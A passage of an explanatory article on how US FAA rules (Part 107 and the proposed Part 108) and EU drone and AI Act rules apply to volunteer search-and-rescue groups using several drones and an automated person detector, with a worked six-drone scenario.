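On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a more permanent solution, Part 108, which would create a standard route to approval for flights beyond visual line of sight. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists "civic interest" among the proposed uses, along with deliveries and surveying. According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, much of the responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the organisation, which would need procedures for maintenance, oversight and safety.

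Part 108 was still not final on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline of 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The White House office that reviews federal regulations had had the final text since 10 July. That text was not public when the FAA submitted it, and it may differ from the proposal.

One disputed part of the proposal could affect searches that also involve helicopters or small planes. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft, but the proposal would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to the drone. The FAA asked for more comments on this in January 2026, and a government audit later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

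### The remote pilot's duties in Europe

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 sorts drone flights by risk. In the open category, which has the lowest risk, the pilot needs no authorisation for each flight but must keep the drone in sight, normally within 120 metres of the ground, and watch for other aircraft. The pilot must also keep away from an emergency response unless the service in charge gives permission. Flights out of sight usually fall into the specific category, where the organisation flying the drones generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

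Many official searches fall outside these rules. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, excludes search and rescue, police and firefighting flights that a public authority carries out or commissions under the state's responsibility. National rules govern these flights unless the country chooses to apply the EU law to them. A volunteer group therefore needs to know whether it is flying on the authority's behalf or on its own.

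### One operator, six drones and one detection

Suppose a volunteer group searches a long valley with six drones and one operator, who is also the only pilot. The detector marks a possible person, the operator confirms the alert, and three rescuers set out on foot.

| Step | United States, under Part 107 | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fly six drones with one pilot | Needs a waiver of the one-drone rule | Depends on the authorisation, or on national rules for a state rescue |
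| Fly them out of sight | Needs another waiver until Part 108 takes effect | Usually needs an authorisation, with the same exception for state rescues |
| Confirm the detection | No rule | No rule now; Article 14 from December 2027 if the detector is high-risk |
| Send the rescuers | No rule | The operator's choice is not covered by the AI Act, but software that makes or recommends it may be high-risk |

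A US flight without the required waivers is illegal even if the operator finds the person. Part 107 doesn't cover how the operator judges images, so a flight with every waiver is still legal if the operator rejects a clear picture of the person after two seconds. The rescue service's own procedures and the general law on negligence would determine whether the operator did anything wrong.

The group could avoid needing a waiver of the one-drone limit by using six pilots and a separate reviewer. Someone who only judges pictures is not flying, so the limit does not apply to them. But it may apply to a reviewer who has a button that sends any of the six drones lower for another picture. Part 107 defines a control station as an interface that the pilot uses to control the flight path, and such a button changes the flight path. Sending the request to the drone's pilot, who can accept it with one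 press, would be legally safer.

A waiver for six drones is meant to keep the flight safe, so it is little evidence that one person can judge their alerts. The service therefore has to set its own limit on alerts per reviewer, and decide who may dismiss a detection that could be a person and when a second reviewer must check it.
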